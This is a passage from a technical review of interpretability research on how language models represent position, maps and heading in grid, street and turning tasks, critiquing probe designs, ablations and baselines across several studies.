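| Whether the chosen move was correct | 286 | mostly layers 12 to 22 |

No units were found for a particular cell, which would have resembled the place cells in animal brains. This result is hard to interpret because the agent was in any one cell in only about 6 to 20 of a format's examples, and correcting for 25 cells made the test 25 times as strict.

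A second control estimated how many units would be significant in all six formats by chance. In some layers and formats, more than half of the units were significant. If half were significant in each format independently, about 4,096 × (1/2)⁶ = 64 units per layer would pass all six tests by chance. Martorell shuffled the unit numbers within each layer, separately for each format, and counted the overlap again. The real counts were significantly higher than the shuffled ones for x, y and the border. For correct moves, the real overlap was 286 units, compared with 12 after shuffling.

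So the overlap is real, but the shared units may not represent location in the same way across formats. The selection required a significant correlation in every format, but not the same sign. A unit that rises with x in JSON and falls with x in the symbol grid would qualify, although no single rule could read x from it in both. If the signs were random, only 1 in 32 of the selected units would have the same sign in all six formats. Reporting the signs would settle this.

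The six prompts also had some words in common, so a unit that correlates with position in all of them could still be a lexical feature, which the task was designed to avoid. All six ended in the same four possible answers and included the model's earlier answers, and both are related to position. An agent in the leftmost column never needs to go left, so a unit that promotes the word "RIGHT" could correlate with x in every format. An agent that has already moved right several times is probably on the right side of the grid, so a unit that counts earlier "RIGHT" answers could also correlate with x.

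This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The 8B model often chose badly in its worst formats, which should weaken the link between position and answer there. The explanation also can't easily account for the border units, because the left and right edges require opposite answers. Those units could instead reflect how many moves the agent has made, if agents tend to start near the edge and move inward. Repeating the analysis on first moves only, and separately for each answer, would test both possibilities.

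### Spatial questions outside the grid

If the shared units represent space in general, they should also respond to other spatial texts. Martorell gave the model 200 spatial questions, such as where to find a book in a described library, and 200 questions on other subjects. The 286 units for correct moves tended to be more active on the spatial questions (p = 0.005). Neither random units from the same layers (p = 0.31) nor the units that tracked the agent's position (p = 0.78) showed this tendency.

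The result therefore doesn't support the idea that the position units belong to a general map. The units that did respond predict whether a move is correct, which is a different property from position. They might track the model's confidence, for example, since a model is probably more confident when its answer is correct.

The response to spatial questions was also small. From the test statistic, the units that responded more to spatial questions account for about 59% of the total rank, where 50% would mean no overall difference. Martorell's spatial examples contain phrases like "to your left" and "behind me", which the other examples lack, so a few units that respond to direction words could produce a difference of this size. Non-spatial questions with phrases like "left the company" and "behind on the rent" would have been a better comparison.

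Silencing the units had little effect. The model reached the goal in 55% of trials without the 286 correct-move units and 59% with them, with 100 trials in each condition. Without the position units, it succeeded in 62% of 50 trials. With samples of this size, a real drop of 10 or 15 points could have gone unnoticed. Martorell ran this test only with JSON, where the coordinates are in the prompt and units specific to that format may be enough. Silencing all the units linked to correct moves in JSON, which made up 59.7% of the total, stopped the model from producing coherent answers, so it was not a usable test.

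Martorell concludes that the model's representation of space depends mostly on the format and has a smaller abstract part. The dependence on format is well supported. In his appendix, he goes further and suggests that most of the units significant in only one format just represent the input text. The abstract part is less certain because the evidence for it comes from units whose signs, link to the answers and role in the task are unclear.

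### Linear and nonlinear probes of an agent's map

A study of another model raises the question of whether linear probes are the right tool. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells. The prompt showed the whole grid in text, with one token per cell. They trained probes on activations from the last tokens before the model began to reason, to classify a given cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the grid.

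These grids avoid the main problem with the relation sentences. Every grid contains one symbol for the agent and one for the goal, so knowing which symbols appear doesn't help locate either one. The model has to get their locations from the order of the symbols and carry that information to the end of the prompt.

A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of cells, and for 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe reached 39.1% on the same grids. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the design of the probe could produce the gap by itself. The probe receives the activation h along with the coordinates (x, y) of the cell in question. A linear probe can only add these inputs, so its score for the label "goal" minus its score for "open" has the form

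w · h + a x + b y + k

Within one grid, h is the same for every cell, so the first term raises or lowers all the cells together and can't change which of them looks most like the goal. The rest of the formula is the same in every grid and is largest at a corner, so the linear probe will favour that corner wherever the goal is. It would fail even if h contained the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible form. A nonlinear probe can compare the coordinates in h with the ones it is given.

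A fair linear test would predict the goal's row and column from h alone. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test for the length of the shortest route to the goal. Before the model reasoned, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.42 and a nonlinear one 0.40. After it reasoned, the values were 0.47 and 0.36. The nonlinear probe had the smaller average error in steps both times, but there is little sign that a nonlinear code matters for route length.

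The recovered map was coarse. On average, the cell with the highest score for the agent or the goal was less than two steps from the true cell, even on the largest grids, but the probe also labelled neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal. The probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. By then the model had worked out its next move and may no longer have needed the map at that point in the text.

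Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the map affects the model's moves. They took pairs of grids that require different moves and patched activations from one into the other. Patching a single layer changed none of 456 actions, even at the grid tokens. Patching all layers together always changed the action, but doing this at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The map is readable at the end of the prompt, but these experiments don't show that the model uses it there.

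This study used only one format for its grids. It also rotated and reflected the grids, which changes the layout but keeps the same symbols. Arghal and colleagues suggest probing other ways of writing the grid. Until someone does, we can't rule out that the probe depends on how this prompt lays out its rows.

### Training on one description and testing on another

When a probe is trained and tested on the same wording, the same tokens give the location in training and testing. The probe could then score perfectly whether the model represents the location or only passes those tokens along. Testing on a different description distinguishes these possibilities, provided the new text doesn't contain those tokens.

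Garg gives an example from probes that detect whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, a classifier given only the letters and words scored 0.97 to 0.99, so an equally high score from a probe would prove little. When the classifier was trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, which is chance. The published probes of the model's activations scored 0.97 on the same transfer. The wording couldn't explain that score, because what the classifier had learned from the wording didn't work on the translations.

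For location, swapping "above" for "over" wouldn't be enough, because their input vectors are probably similar, and Barenholtz's results show how much a probe can get from such similarities. Switching from coordinates to a drawn grid changes the input much more, because nothing in the drawing resembles the 3 in "x = 3". If a probe trained on coordinates to predict the agent's column also worked on the drawing, that would be strong evidence that the model computes the column from both.

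Martorell's data come closest to this test, and the probes failed it, but the overfitting and possible offsets may explain the failure. A better test could use only first moves, so that the prompts share no earlier answers, and ask the model a question unrelated to direction. If the probes still failed, the model might have no shared map, or it might be unable to read one of the formats. Testing only on trials that the model solves in both formats would help distinguish these explanations.

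Neither grid task involves a heading. The prompts also state the agent's current position at every step, so the model never has to work it out by adding up moves.

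## A small GPT-2 trained on walks through a grid

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that never gives a position. A typical walk begins "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef NORTH gh". The two-letter names are places on a 4×4 grid, and the capitalised words are the moves between them. Every walk has new random names, so a model can't memorise where "cd" is. When a walk returns to an earlier place by a new route, the model can predict the place's name only if it works out from the moves that the walk has been there before.

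### Three training regimes

Baumgartner and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and trained it from scratch in three ways.

| Model | Text it reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk model | random walks of 120 steps | the next token, throughout the walk |
| Full-tour model | a tour that visits all 16 places once, then a start and a goal | a shortest path from start to goal |
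| Partial-walk model | a random walk of 10 to 50 steps, then a start and a goal | a shortest path from start to goal |

The partial-walk model wasn't a fresh start. It was the full-tour model with further training on the new texts.

The random-walk model generalised best. It predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids, which are larger than any it had trained on. The full-tour model solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but it solved only 3.6% of paths between opposite edges of a 5×5 grid and none when the tour had a different length. The partial-walk model scored above 97% for walks of 10 to 50 steps but averaged 42.2% on 5×5 grids.

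The random-walk model's accuracy also depended on how much of the walk it had read: 100% after two or three steps, 71% after about 11, and above 96% beyond 30. Early in the walk, the model scored reversing its last move slightly higher than a typical alternative, by 0.114 on a log scale. That makes reversing only about 12% more likely, but it is enough to decide the answer if the model always takes its top choice. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model starts with this simple rule and switches to a map as the walk gets longer.

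The dip may have a simpler cause. Going back always leads to a place whose name is in the text. After 11 steps, most other moves could lead to a place the walk hasn't reached, and no model could predict its random name. Whether this matters depends on how the team scored moves to unvisited places.

### Removing the direction words

The central experiment tests when the model stops needing the direction words. It uses loops, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the correct next token is "aa". The model processes the text normally up to a chosen layer. At the input to that layer, the researchers set the activation of every direction token except the last to zero:

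hᵢ = 0 if token i is an earlier direction word; otherwise hᵢ stays the same

The place names and the final "EAST" keep their activations. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researchers check whether the model still outputs "aa".

Zeroing at layer 1 removes the direction words before attention can copy information from them to other tokens. Zeroing at layer 8 happens after seven layers of attention, so any information already copied to other tokens remains.

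| Model and task | Zeroing in early layers | Zeroing in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk model, 2-step loops | 65% at layer 1 | 100% from layer 2 |
| Random-walk model, loops of 4 to 12 steps | near zero | 100% from layer 8 |
| Both shortest-path models, shortest paths | low | gradual recovery, with no sudden jump |

The two-step loops, such as "aa NORTH bb SOUTH", are easy to complete. In layer 1, several attention heads attend from a direction word to the place before the current one, which is the right answer whenever the walker turns back. In this example, "aa" is also the only place in the text besides "bb".

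The random-walk model could also use a shortcut on longer loops, because the answer is always the first name in the text. It evidently doesn't rely on this shortcut, since zeroing the direction words made a difference at at least one layer.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the random-walk model has a self-sufficient map by layer 8, while the shortest-path models depend on the direction words throughout. But they tested the shortest-path models on a different task. A shortest path can require several correct moves and depend on connections all over the grid, whereas a loop requires one name. This difference in tasks could explain some of the contrast between a sudden and a gradual recovery.

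### One loop by hand

Suppose "aa" is at (0, 0), east adds 1 to the first coordinate, and north adds 1 to the second.

| Text | Position | What remains after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (0, 0) | aa |
| NORTH bb | (0, 1) | bb |
| WEST cc | (−1, 1) | cc |
| SOUTH dd | (−1, 0) | dd |
| EAST ? | (0, 0) | EAST |

Without the earlier direction words, the text shows that "dd" is next to "cc", but not on which side. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each step changes the colour of the square, so a step from "dd" could lead back to "aa" or "cc" but never to "bb". Choosing at random between "aa" and "cc" would be right half the time. The model scores near zero when the words disappear early, so it must usually give a wrong answer, plausibly "cc", given the early circuit that reverses the last move.

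To answer "aa", the model must have stored information that implies "aa" is one step east of "dd". The simplest possibility is that each place token holds its own coordinates. The model would then add (1, 0) to the position of "dd" and look up the place at (0, 0). The place tokens could instead hold copies of the moves, not yet added up, with "NORTH" stored at "bb", "WEST" at "cc" and "SOUTH" at "dd". Or the final "EAST" token may already contain the answer by layer 8, in which case the zeroing comes too late to change it.

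Copying seems unlikely to explain the jump at layer 8, because attention can copy a word to the next token in a single layer. The zeroing test can't rule out an early answer, so the case for stored coordinates depends on the probes. A linear probe predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and about 0.93 at layer 8. It read the place tokens, which come before the final direction word and so can't contain the answer to a question that comes later. For comparison, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reported best scores of 0.37 to 0.40 for spatial variables in general-purpose models.

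If the walks began at random places, an R² of 0.93 also requires more than adding up moves, because the sum only gives a position relative to the start. The model would have to infer where the edges are from how far the walk has gone in each direction.

Baumgartner and colleagues also report that the probe's directions for x and y are nearly perpendicular (cosine about −0.04), and take this as a sign of a true coordinate system. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are typically about as close to perpendicular.

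In the last two layers, a different grouping replaces the coordinates. Corners form four clusters, edge places cluster by the moves they allow, and the four central places form a single cluster. Martorell's border units in Llama might arise for a similar reason, since an agent at the border has fewer legal moves.

### A sharper test in Manhattan

Neither of the later studies closest to this one repeats the loop experiment, but *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a version that avoids its main weakness. The model has 48 layers and learned from random routes through Manhattan. Each training text gives an origin and a destination, then a series of moves such as "N" and "SW", with no place names along the way.

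They removed either the position information or the move information from the earlier tokens, rather than zeroing whole tokens. They then reran the model for the final token alone, so the model had to recompute the current position from the edited tokens. The scores are how often they could read the current intersection from the final token, on routes of 27 to 34 moves.

| Removed from earlier tokens | Current intersection read correctly |
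|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% |
| Moves | 99.0% |
| All positions | 14.8% |
| All positions except the latest | 60.0% |
| All positions except the last six | 91.7% |

So the model carries its position forward as a state variable and updates it, rather than adding up the whole list of moves each time. Removing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect.

To test the position update itself, the researchers steered the model by inserting the feature for one intersection, then gave it a move and checked which intersection's feature grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. They also replaced the taxi's encoded position with that of another intersection next to the goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that leads to the goal from the new position, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

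The model also represents a direction that is not written in the text. A two-dimensional part of the activation encodes the bearing from the current intersection to the destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Removing this part cut the share of distant goals reached from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of moves stayed legal. The bearing differs from the taxi's heading because it is the same whichever way the taxi faces.

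These results revise the conclusion of Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, that the same model's map was incoherent. The street map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible orientations. Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to long routes far from the goal, where the signal for the current position weakens and similar intersections interfere with it. When they reinforced the correct position after each move, the share of routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

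### Positions and word counts

On an open grid, counts of the four direction words are enough to locate the walker relative to the start, so a model that tracks position and a model that tallies words would store the same numbers. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows how a transformer can keep the tally. Its models have one or two layers and read up to eight moves, written as L, R, D and U. In the first layer, attention gives nearly equal weight to every move so far. The vectors for L and R point in opposite directions, as do those for U and D, so opposite moves cancel out. After t moves, the average is

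(1/t) Σ a(cᵢ) ≈ A (x, y) / t

where a(cᵢ) is the vector for move i and A is a fixed table of weights. For "R U R D", the position is (2, 0) and the average is (0.5, 0). A separate code for t distinguishes this from (4, 0) after eight moves.

Models trained with different end points and obstacles had nearly the same code after this step. They also gave different codes to some positions that allow exactly the same next moves, a distinction that predicting the next move does not require. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, predicted the moves equally well but mixed the coordinates with other information.

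This mechanism isn't specifically spatial. It would work just as well on a list of deposits and withdrawals in two currencies. Baumgartner's task also requires the model to match a position to a name, but the moves still come from four words with one meaning each, and none of them describes climbing, turning back or giving up. The experiment shows that a model can sum moves into a position, but it can't show whether the model has any notion of motion independent of those words.

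The patching results have the same limitation. Baumgartner and colleagues copied the output of layer 1 at a direction word into a walk with a different direction word. In 97.4% of 1,000 trials, the model predicted the place the copied direction leads to in the new walk. The copied activation therefore works from any starting place. But it came from a direction word, so it may encode only which word that was.

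A model trained on two vocabularies would allow a better test. Half of the walks could use "NORTH" and the other three compass words, and the other half could use four invented words for the same moves. Researchers could then train a coordinate probe on one half and test it on the other, much as Martorell did with formats. *MapFormer* (2025) also makes the vocabulary harder, by mixing in tokens that don't change the position, so the model has to learn which tokens are moves.

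The word-count explanation is less plausible for Manhattan, because its streets are irregular and the same moves in a different order can lead to different intersections. Order is essential in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), where models track objects through a series of shuffles, so averaging the shuffles would not have been enough. The models mostly combined neighbouring shuffles into larger and larger groups, sometimes after a shortcut that ruled out half of the possible results.

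### Exploration and shortest paths

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that models learn a map from exploratory data and shortcuts from goal-directed data. The Manhattan models fit that pattern. The last column gives the share of valid routes when random legal turns replaced three quarters of the model's moves.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Valid routes with detours |
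|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 12.7% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 17.1% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99.6% | 74% |

The random walks also provide the most data, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Going from 2.9 to 31 million routes barely helped, even with a much larger model, while the next threefold increase came with a very large improvement. Beckmann and colleagues also found that a much narrower model trained on random walks did as well, at 99.7%.

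The low scores for shortest paths partly reflect how the researchers read the activations. Beckmann and colleagues compared each activation with the average activation for every intersection. In the shortest-path model, this method identified the taxi's current intersection only about 19% of the time. Vafa and colleagues had trained a linear probe on the same model's last layer and got 91%. The model may therefore contain the taxi's location in a form that the simpler method misses.

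The models in Baumgartner's study also receive different amounts of feedback. The random-walk model learns from every token in a 120-step walk, while the shortest-path models learn only from the path at the end, which averages four places. Training a shortest-path model to predict its walks too would help separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

The training objective does matter. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small models trained on the same random routes. One also learned to predict its own next activation, a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). A probe for where each street leads scored 94.8% on the model with this added objective and 81.9% on the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead also makes models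 of Manhattan more consistent. Goal-directed training, however, doesn't always prevent a model from learning the layout. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), transformers trained to find goals in new grids and mazes learned the structure of each one from exploratory walks in the prompt.

### Older work on mazes and robot programs

Earlier studies of mazes focus more on layout than on movement. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small models on mazes written as lists of connected cells, and could reconstruct a whole maze from the activation at one token. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features for single connections. Switching on a feature could make the model take a path through a wall, as if the connection existed,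 but switching features off worked less well.

In one of the two models, each of these features is active just after the text states a particular connection, so it would count as lexical. It also represents part of the maze, since the model uses it to choose a path. Both descriptions fit here because every cell has its own token and every connection has essentially one wording.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The instructions include "move", "turnLeft" and "turnRight". Because the robot moves in the direction it is facing, its position depends on the order of the instructions as well as how many of each there are. For example, "move, turnRight, move" and "turnRight, move, move" end in different places.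 The training text showed the grid before and after each program, but never in between.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's heading, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle as the model wrote each instruction. A probe might succeed by reading a stored list of instructions and working out the robot's state itself. To test this, they changed what the instructions mean, recalculated the robot's path and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only the list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the original ones. The scores combine all three properties.

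| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes always scored best with the real meanings, which is evidence that the model tracks the robot to some extent. But they still scored fairly well with the wrong meanings, so much of the original score may not depend on this tracking.

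The two controls are also hard to compare with the original. Swapping left and right only mirrors the path, so a probe could easily convert the real state into the new one, and a small drop is expected either way. In the full reassignment, four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the real language, so its heading changes far more often, which could lower the score by itself. Exchanging only "move" and "turnLeft" would keep one instruction that moves the robot and two that turn it, without mirroring the path. Reporting heading separately would show whether the model tracks which way the robot faces as well as where it is.

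## Movement and heading in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues tested general-purpose models and, unlike in the Karel study, scored heading and position separately. They report results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

### Relations, turns and programs

The study has three tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic, with 2,000 training examples and 200 test questions for each task in each language. In the relation task, each question gives facts such as "B is left of A" and "C is behind B", and the answer is the position of one object relative to another. In the turn task, each question gives a compass heading and two to ten turns, and the answer is the final heading. In the program task, each question gives a starting point and a series of operations that move, reflect,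 rotate or scale a position in three dimensions, and the answer is the final coordinates.

The program task involves movement but not heading. "Move forward" always adds to the same coordinate, and a rotation moves the position around an axis instead of changing the direction a traveller faces.

Every question has four options. The prompt ends with "The answer is", and the model has to produce a letter as its next token, so it can't write out intermediate steps.

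### A heading as two numbers

Degrees are a poor target for a linear probe, because 0° and 360° are the same heading and 270° is only a quarter turn from 0°. An and colleagues instead coded each heading θ as a point on a circle:

(cos θ, sin θ)

East is 0° and north is 90°. A right turn subtracts 90°, a left turn adds 90°, and turning around adds 180°. In one of the study's examples, a traveller starts out facing north.

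| Instruction | θ | (cos θ, sin θ) | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90° | (0, 1) | north |
| Turn right | 0° | (1, 0) | east |
| Turn left | 90° | (0, 1) | north |
| Turn around | 270° | (0, −1) | south |
| Turn right | 180° | (−1, 0) | west |

The answer is west, a word that appears in the prompt only as one of the four options.

A linear probe trained on this coding would also detect heading in a model that had a separate feature for each direction. It could compute the first number as the east feature minus the west feature, and the second as the north feature minus the south feature.

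### Probe scores and word counts

The table shows the English results for the instruction-tuned models. Each R² comes from the layer where the probe did best.

| Task | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B | Probe R², Qwen2.5-7B | Probe R², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Turns | 28% | 2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Programs | 62% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.39 |

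Qwen answered 56 of 200 questions about turns correctly (28%). Guessing would get 50 right on average (25%), typically varying by about six. Qwen's accuracy was 28% in Chinese and 26% in Arabic. Wrong answers tended to be common directions such as north and east.

An and colleagues conclude that the models partly represent relations and positions but do not represent heading as a variable they can manipulate. The positive scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe could get similar scores from the words alone.

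In the relation task, every fact is a step of one unit, and the answer is the sum of the steps on the chain that connects the two objects. Facts off the chain don't matter. A probe that simply subtracted every "left" from every "right" would include those irrelevant facts, but it would still be partly correct. If the task generator picks each object's reference point evenly from the earlier objects, an average question has 6.5 facts, about 2.76 of them on the chain. The score for counting words is then

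R² = facts on the chain / all facts = 2.76 / 6.5 ≈ 0.42

The real probes scored 0.37 and 0.38. An and colleagues give no word-count baseline, but this estimate suggests the relation scores are not evidence that the models combined the facts into a layout.

Word counts would also help in the program task, because moves add up, but the reflections, rotations and changes of scale make a word-count baseline harder to calculate. Qwen's probe was off by 1.9 units on average, a much weaker result than the clear position code in the GPT-2 model that Baumgartner and colleagues trained on walks.

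Word counts don't help a linear probe in the turn task, because no turn phrase favours any final heading. "Turn right" leads from north to east but from south to west. The starting heading is almost useless too. After one random turn from north, the traveller is equally likely to face east, west or south, and the average of those headings as unit vectors is (0, −1/3). Each further turn multiplies the average by −1/3, so after four turns its length is about 0.01.

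A linear probe with access only to the words would therefore score about zero, while one with access to the computed heading could score close to 1, so the turn task is the most informative of the three. The result is good evidence that the tested activations contain no linear code for the final heading, although the probe could miss a nonlinear code.

Llama scored between 0% and 4% on every task in every language, much worse than picking letters at random. It probably started its replies with something other than a letter, so its accuracy doesn't measure spatial ability. Its probe scores were about as good as Qwen's.

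Some of the reported values also conflict. For programs, the text gives Qwen's best R² as about 0.25 near layer 16, while the table gives 0.40 at layer 20. For headings, the text gives a limit of 0.15, while every value in the table is within about 0.01 of zero. The table lists layer 31 as the best layer for the base version of Qwen, which has only 28 layers. Some Chinese and Arabic entries are identical, including their error measures. The heading scores are consistently near zero, but small differences between the other scores are unreliable.

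### Compass features without a heading

An and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the layers where the probes did best. They classified 3–5% of the features as spatially selective, including some that respond to particular compass directions, coordinate ranges or axes.

The compass features may detect the words "north" and "east" rather than the direction the traveller faces. If one feature were active when the traveller faced north and another when the traveller faced east, a linear probe could read the heading from them, which seems to conflict with the probe results. Every turn question contains all four compass words in its options and repeats one as the starting heading. Word detectors would therefore look selective for compass directions without containing any information about the final heading.

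This explanation is an inference, since An and colleagues report no test that separates the words from the heading. Researchers could test it by removing the options and describing the starting direction without a compass word, as in "You are facing the sunrise. Turn around. Turn around." A feature that represents facing east should respond at the end, while a detector for the word "east" should not.

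The selective features for different tasks overlapped by only 12–18%. An and colleagues interpret this as a sign that different spatial computations use mostly different features, but their dictionaries may exaggerate the separation. They trained a separate dictionary of 114,688 features for each task and language, on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, all from that task's prompts. The dictionaries could easily specialise in the wording of one prompt template, so a low overlap doesn't show that the model itself uses separate features.

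### Patching and ablation

In the patching experiment, An and colleagues changed one operation in a program, for example from "move left" to "move right". They then copied the model's activations on the changed program into its run on the original. The model's output shifted towards the changed program's answer, most strongly at layers 14 to 18 and very little at the final layers.

This shows that the middle layers contain information that affects the answer. That information may be the updated position or the word that differs between the programs. Unlike the Manhattan experiment in the previous section, this experiment didn't remove moves and positions separately. An and colleagues report no patching result for headings.

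They also removed the most important spatial features. Accuracy fell by 29% on turns and 14.5% on programs, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. The 29% can't be in percentage points, because Qwen's accuracy was at most 28% before the removal. If it is a relative drop, accuracy fell from 28% to about 20%.

That would be 40 correct answers out of 200, ten fewer than guessing gives on average. A model that is already guessing isn't using the heading to answer, so the drop could be due to chance or to replies that weren't valid letters, and it is not good evidence that the features represent heading. The program result is better evidence because Qwen performed well above chance, but removing a detector for the word "right" could also make that task harder.

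### Turning on the spot in a room

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested heading with a different task. The text describes someone in a room who sees an object, turns left or right by 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360°, and sees another object. After two to five turns, the model has to name the object now in view, or answer "unknown" if the person hasn't faced that way before.

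In one example, the person starts facing a plate, turns left 90° to face a faucet, and then turns right 180° to face a wardrobe. After a full turn, the person faces the wardrobe again, and a final left turn of 90° brings the plate back into view. Answering correctly requires tracking the current heading and remembering what the person saw in that direction.

However, a simple rule does well without tracking the heading. It repeats the last object if the final turn is 0° or 360°, and otherwise answers "unknown". If all five angles are equally likely, two in five final turns leave the view unchanged, and the rule gets all of those right. For the others, the chance that the new view is unfamiliar falls by a fifth with each earlier turn. With n turns, the rule's expected accuracy is

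0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

| | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule without a heading (calculated) | 88% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 38% | 39% | 35% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 41% | 36% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 74% | 68% | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, immediate answer | 84% | 77% | 73% | 70% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 93% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 86% |
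| Qwen3-VL-32B, immediate answer | 78% | 71% | 68% | 64% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 98% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-32B stays close to the rule at every length, but this doesn't prove it uses the rule. The smallest models do much worse, so a missing heading can't be their only problem. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen also trained on images, named the wrong object after a turn of 0°.

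The probes in this study read the activation at the end of each turn instruction. In most layers, they recovered the turn's direction and angle with more than 99% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the text had just stated both. They were much less accurate for the person's heading relative to the start. Even above-chance accuracy on heading could come from the wording, because after the first turn the stated angle alone gives the correct heading 80% of the time.

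In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heading became easier to read over the first 20 layers and harder over the last eight. Yang and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a prompt with the final turn reversed. The few heads with large effects were mostly in the last eight layers. One attended to all the candidate answers, and others to the answer the model chose.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the heading but have difficulty connecting it with the right object. Difficulty making that connection is consistent with the wrong answers, but the low probe scores suggest that the heading itself is often missing or unclear. Their probes recovered individual turns much better than the resulting heading, and the low heading scores broadly fit those of An and colleagues. But the results don't show that the heading is completely absent in every model.

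### Turning around near a painting

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday problems. Many involved facing, turning or moving relative to a person or landmark. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The full set had 433 problems, each with two possible answers.

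These problems separate location from heading, because turning around changes what is in front of Ali but not what is north of Ali. A model that represents Ali's location and heading separately should get both kinds of question right. A model that always responds to "turns around" with the opposite direction would get front and back right but north and south wrong.

The next table shows results for people and for Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched their answers. Gemma's score is the correct answer's raw output score (logit) minus the wrong answer's, so a negative value means the wrong answer scored higher.

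| Relation | Landmark | People correct | Gemma's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to Ali's body, such as "in front of" | distant, such as Chicago | 75% | 4.5 |
| Relative to Ali's body | nearby, such as a painting | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass direction | distant | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass direction | nearby | 58% | −7.3 |

The rule of choosing the opposite direction could explain why Gemma did worse on compass directions, but not why the landmark mattered. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago brings to mind a map on which north is fixed, while a painting suggests an indoor scene where people rarely use compass directions. They call this pattern matching, meaning that the whole content of a problem shapes the response, including details that shouldn't affect the answer.

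People's mistakes were fairly consistent. A second group later repeated the problems they had got wrong, and their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. Some of the problems were flawed, though. In one, Milwaukee is south of Mark and Mark goes west, which puts him northwest of the city, but the options are "Northeast" and "Southeast".

To look for the cause inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan made two kinds of small change to each problem. One changed the relation and the correct answer, such as "north" to "south". The other changed only the content, such as "painting" to "vase". They then patched each attention head's output from the changed problem into the original, and measured how much the correct answer's lead changed:

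Δ = lead in the original − lead after patching

Heads counted as content-sensitive if they were more sensitive to content than to relations, and as abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true. The activations of the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better. Setting these heads to zero quickly weakened the match between Gemma and people, whereas removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random ones. The same pattern appeared across 15 models.

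This is good evidence that content-sensitive heads make the models' errors resemble people's. It is weaker evidence that the models solve the problems by pattern matching, because the outcome was similarity to people, not accuracy. People's accuracy varied with the content, so removing these heads should reduce the similarity almost by design. Across the 15 models, removing them also lowered accuracy more than removing the others, but the statistical evidence was much weaker. In Gemma 4 12B alone, removing random heads appears to have reduced accuracy more.

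Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the models also contain abstract representations and may have world models. Their results complicate the search for a turning feature because a feature might respond to "turns around" only in some settings, so researchers should vary the landmark as well as the direction words. A feature that responds when Ali turns around near Chicago but not near a painting would neither simply detect words nor reliably represent the situation.

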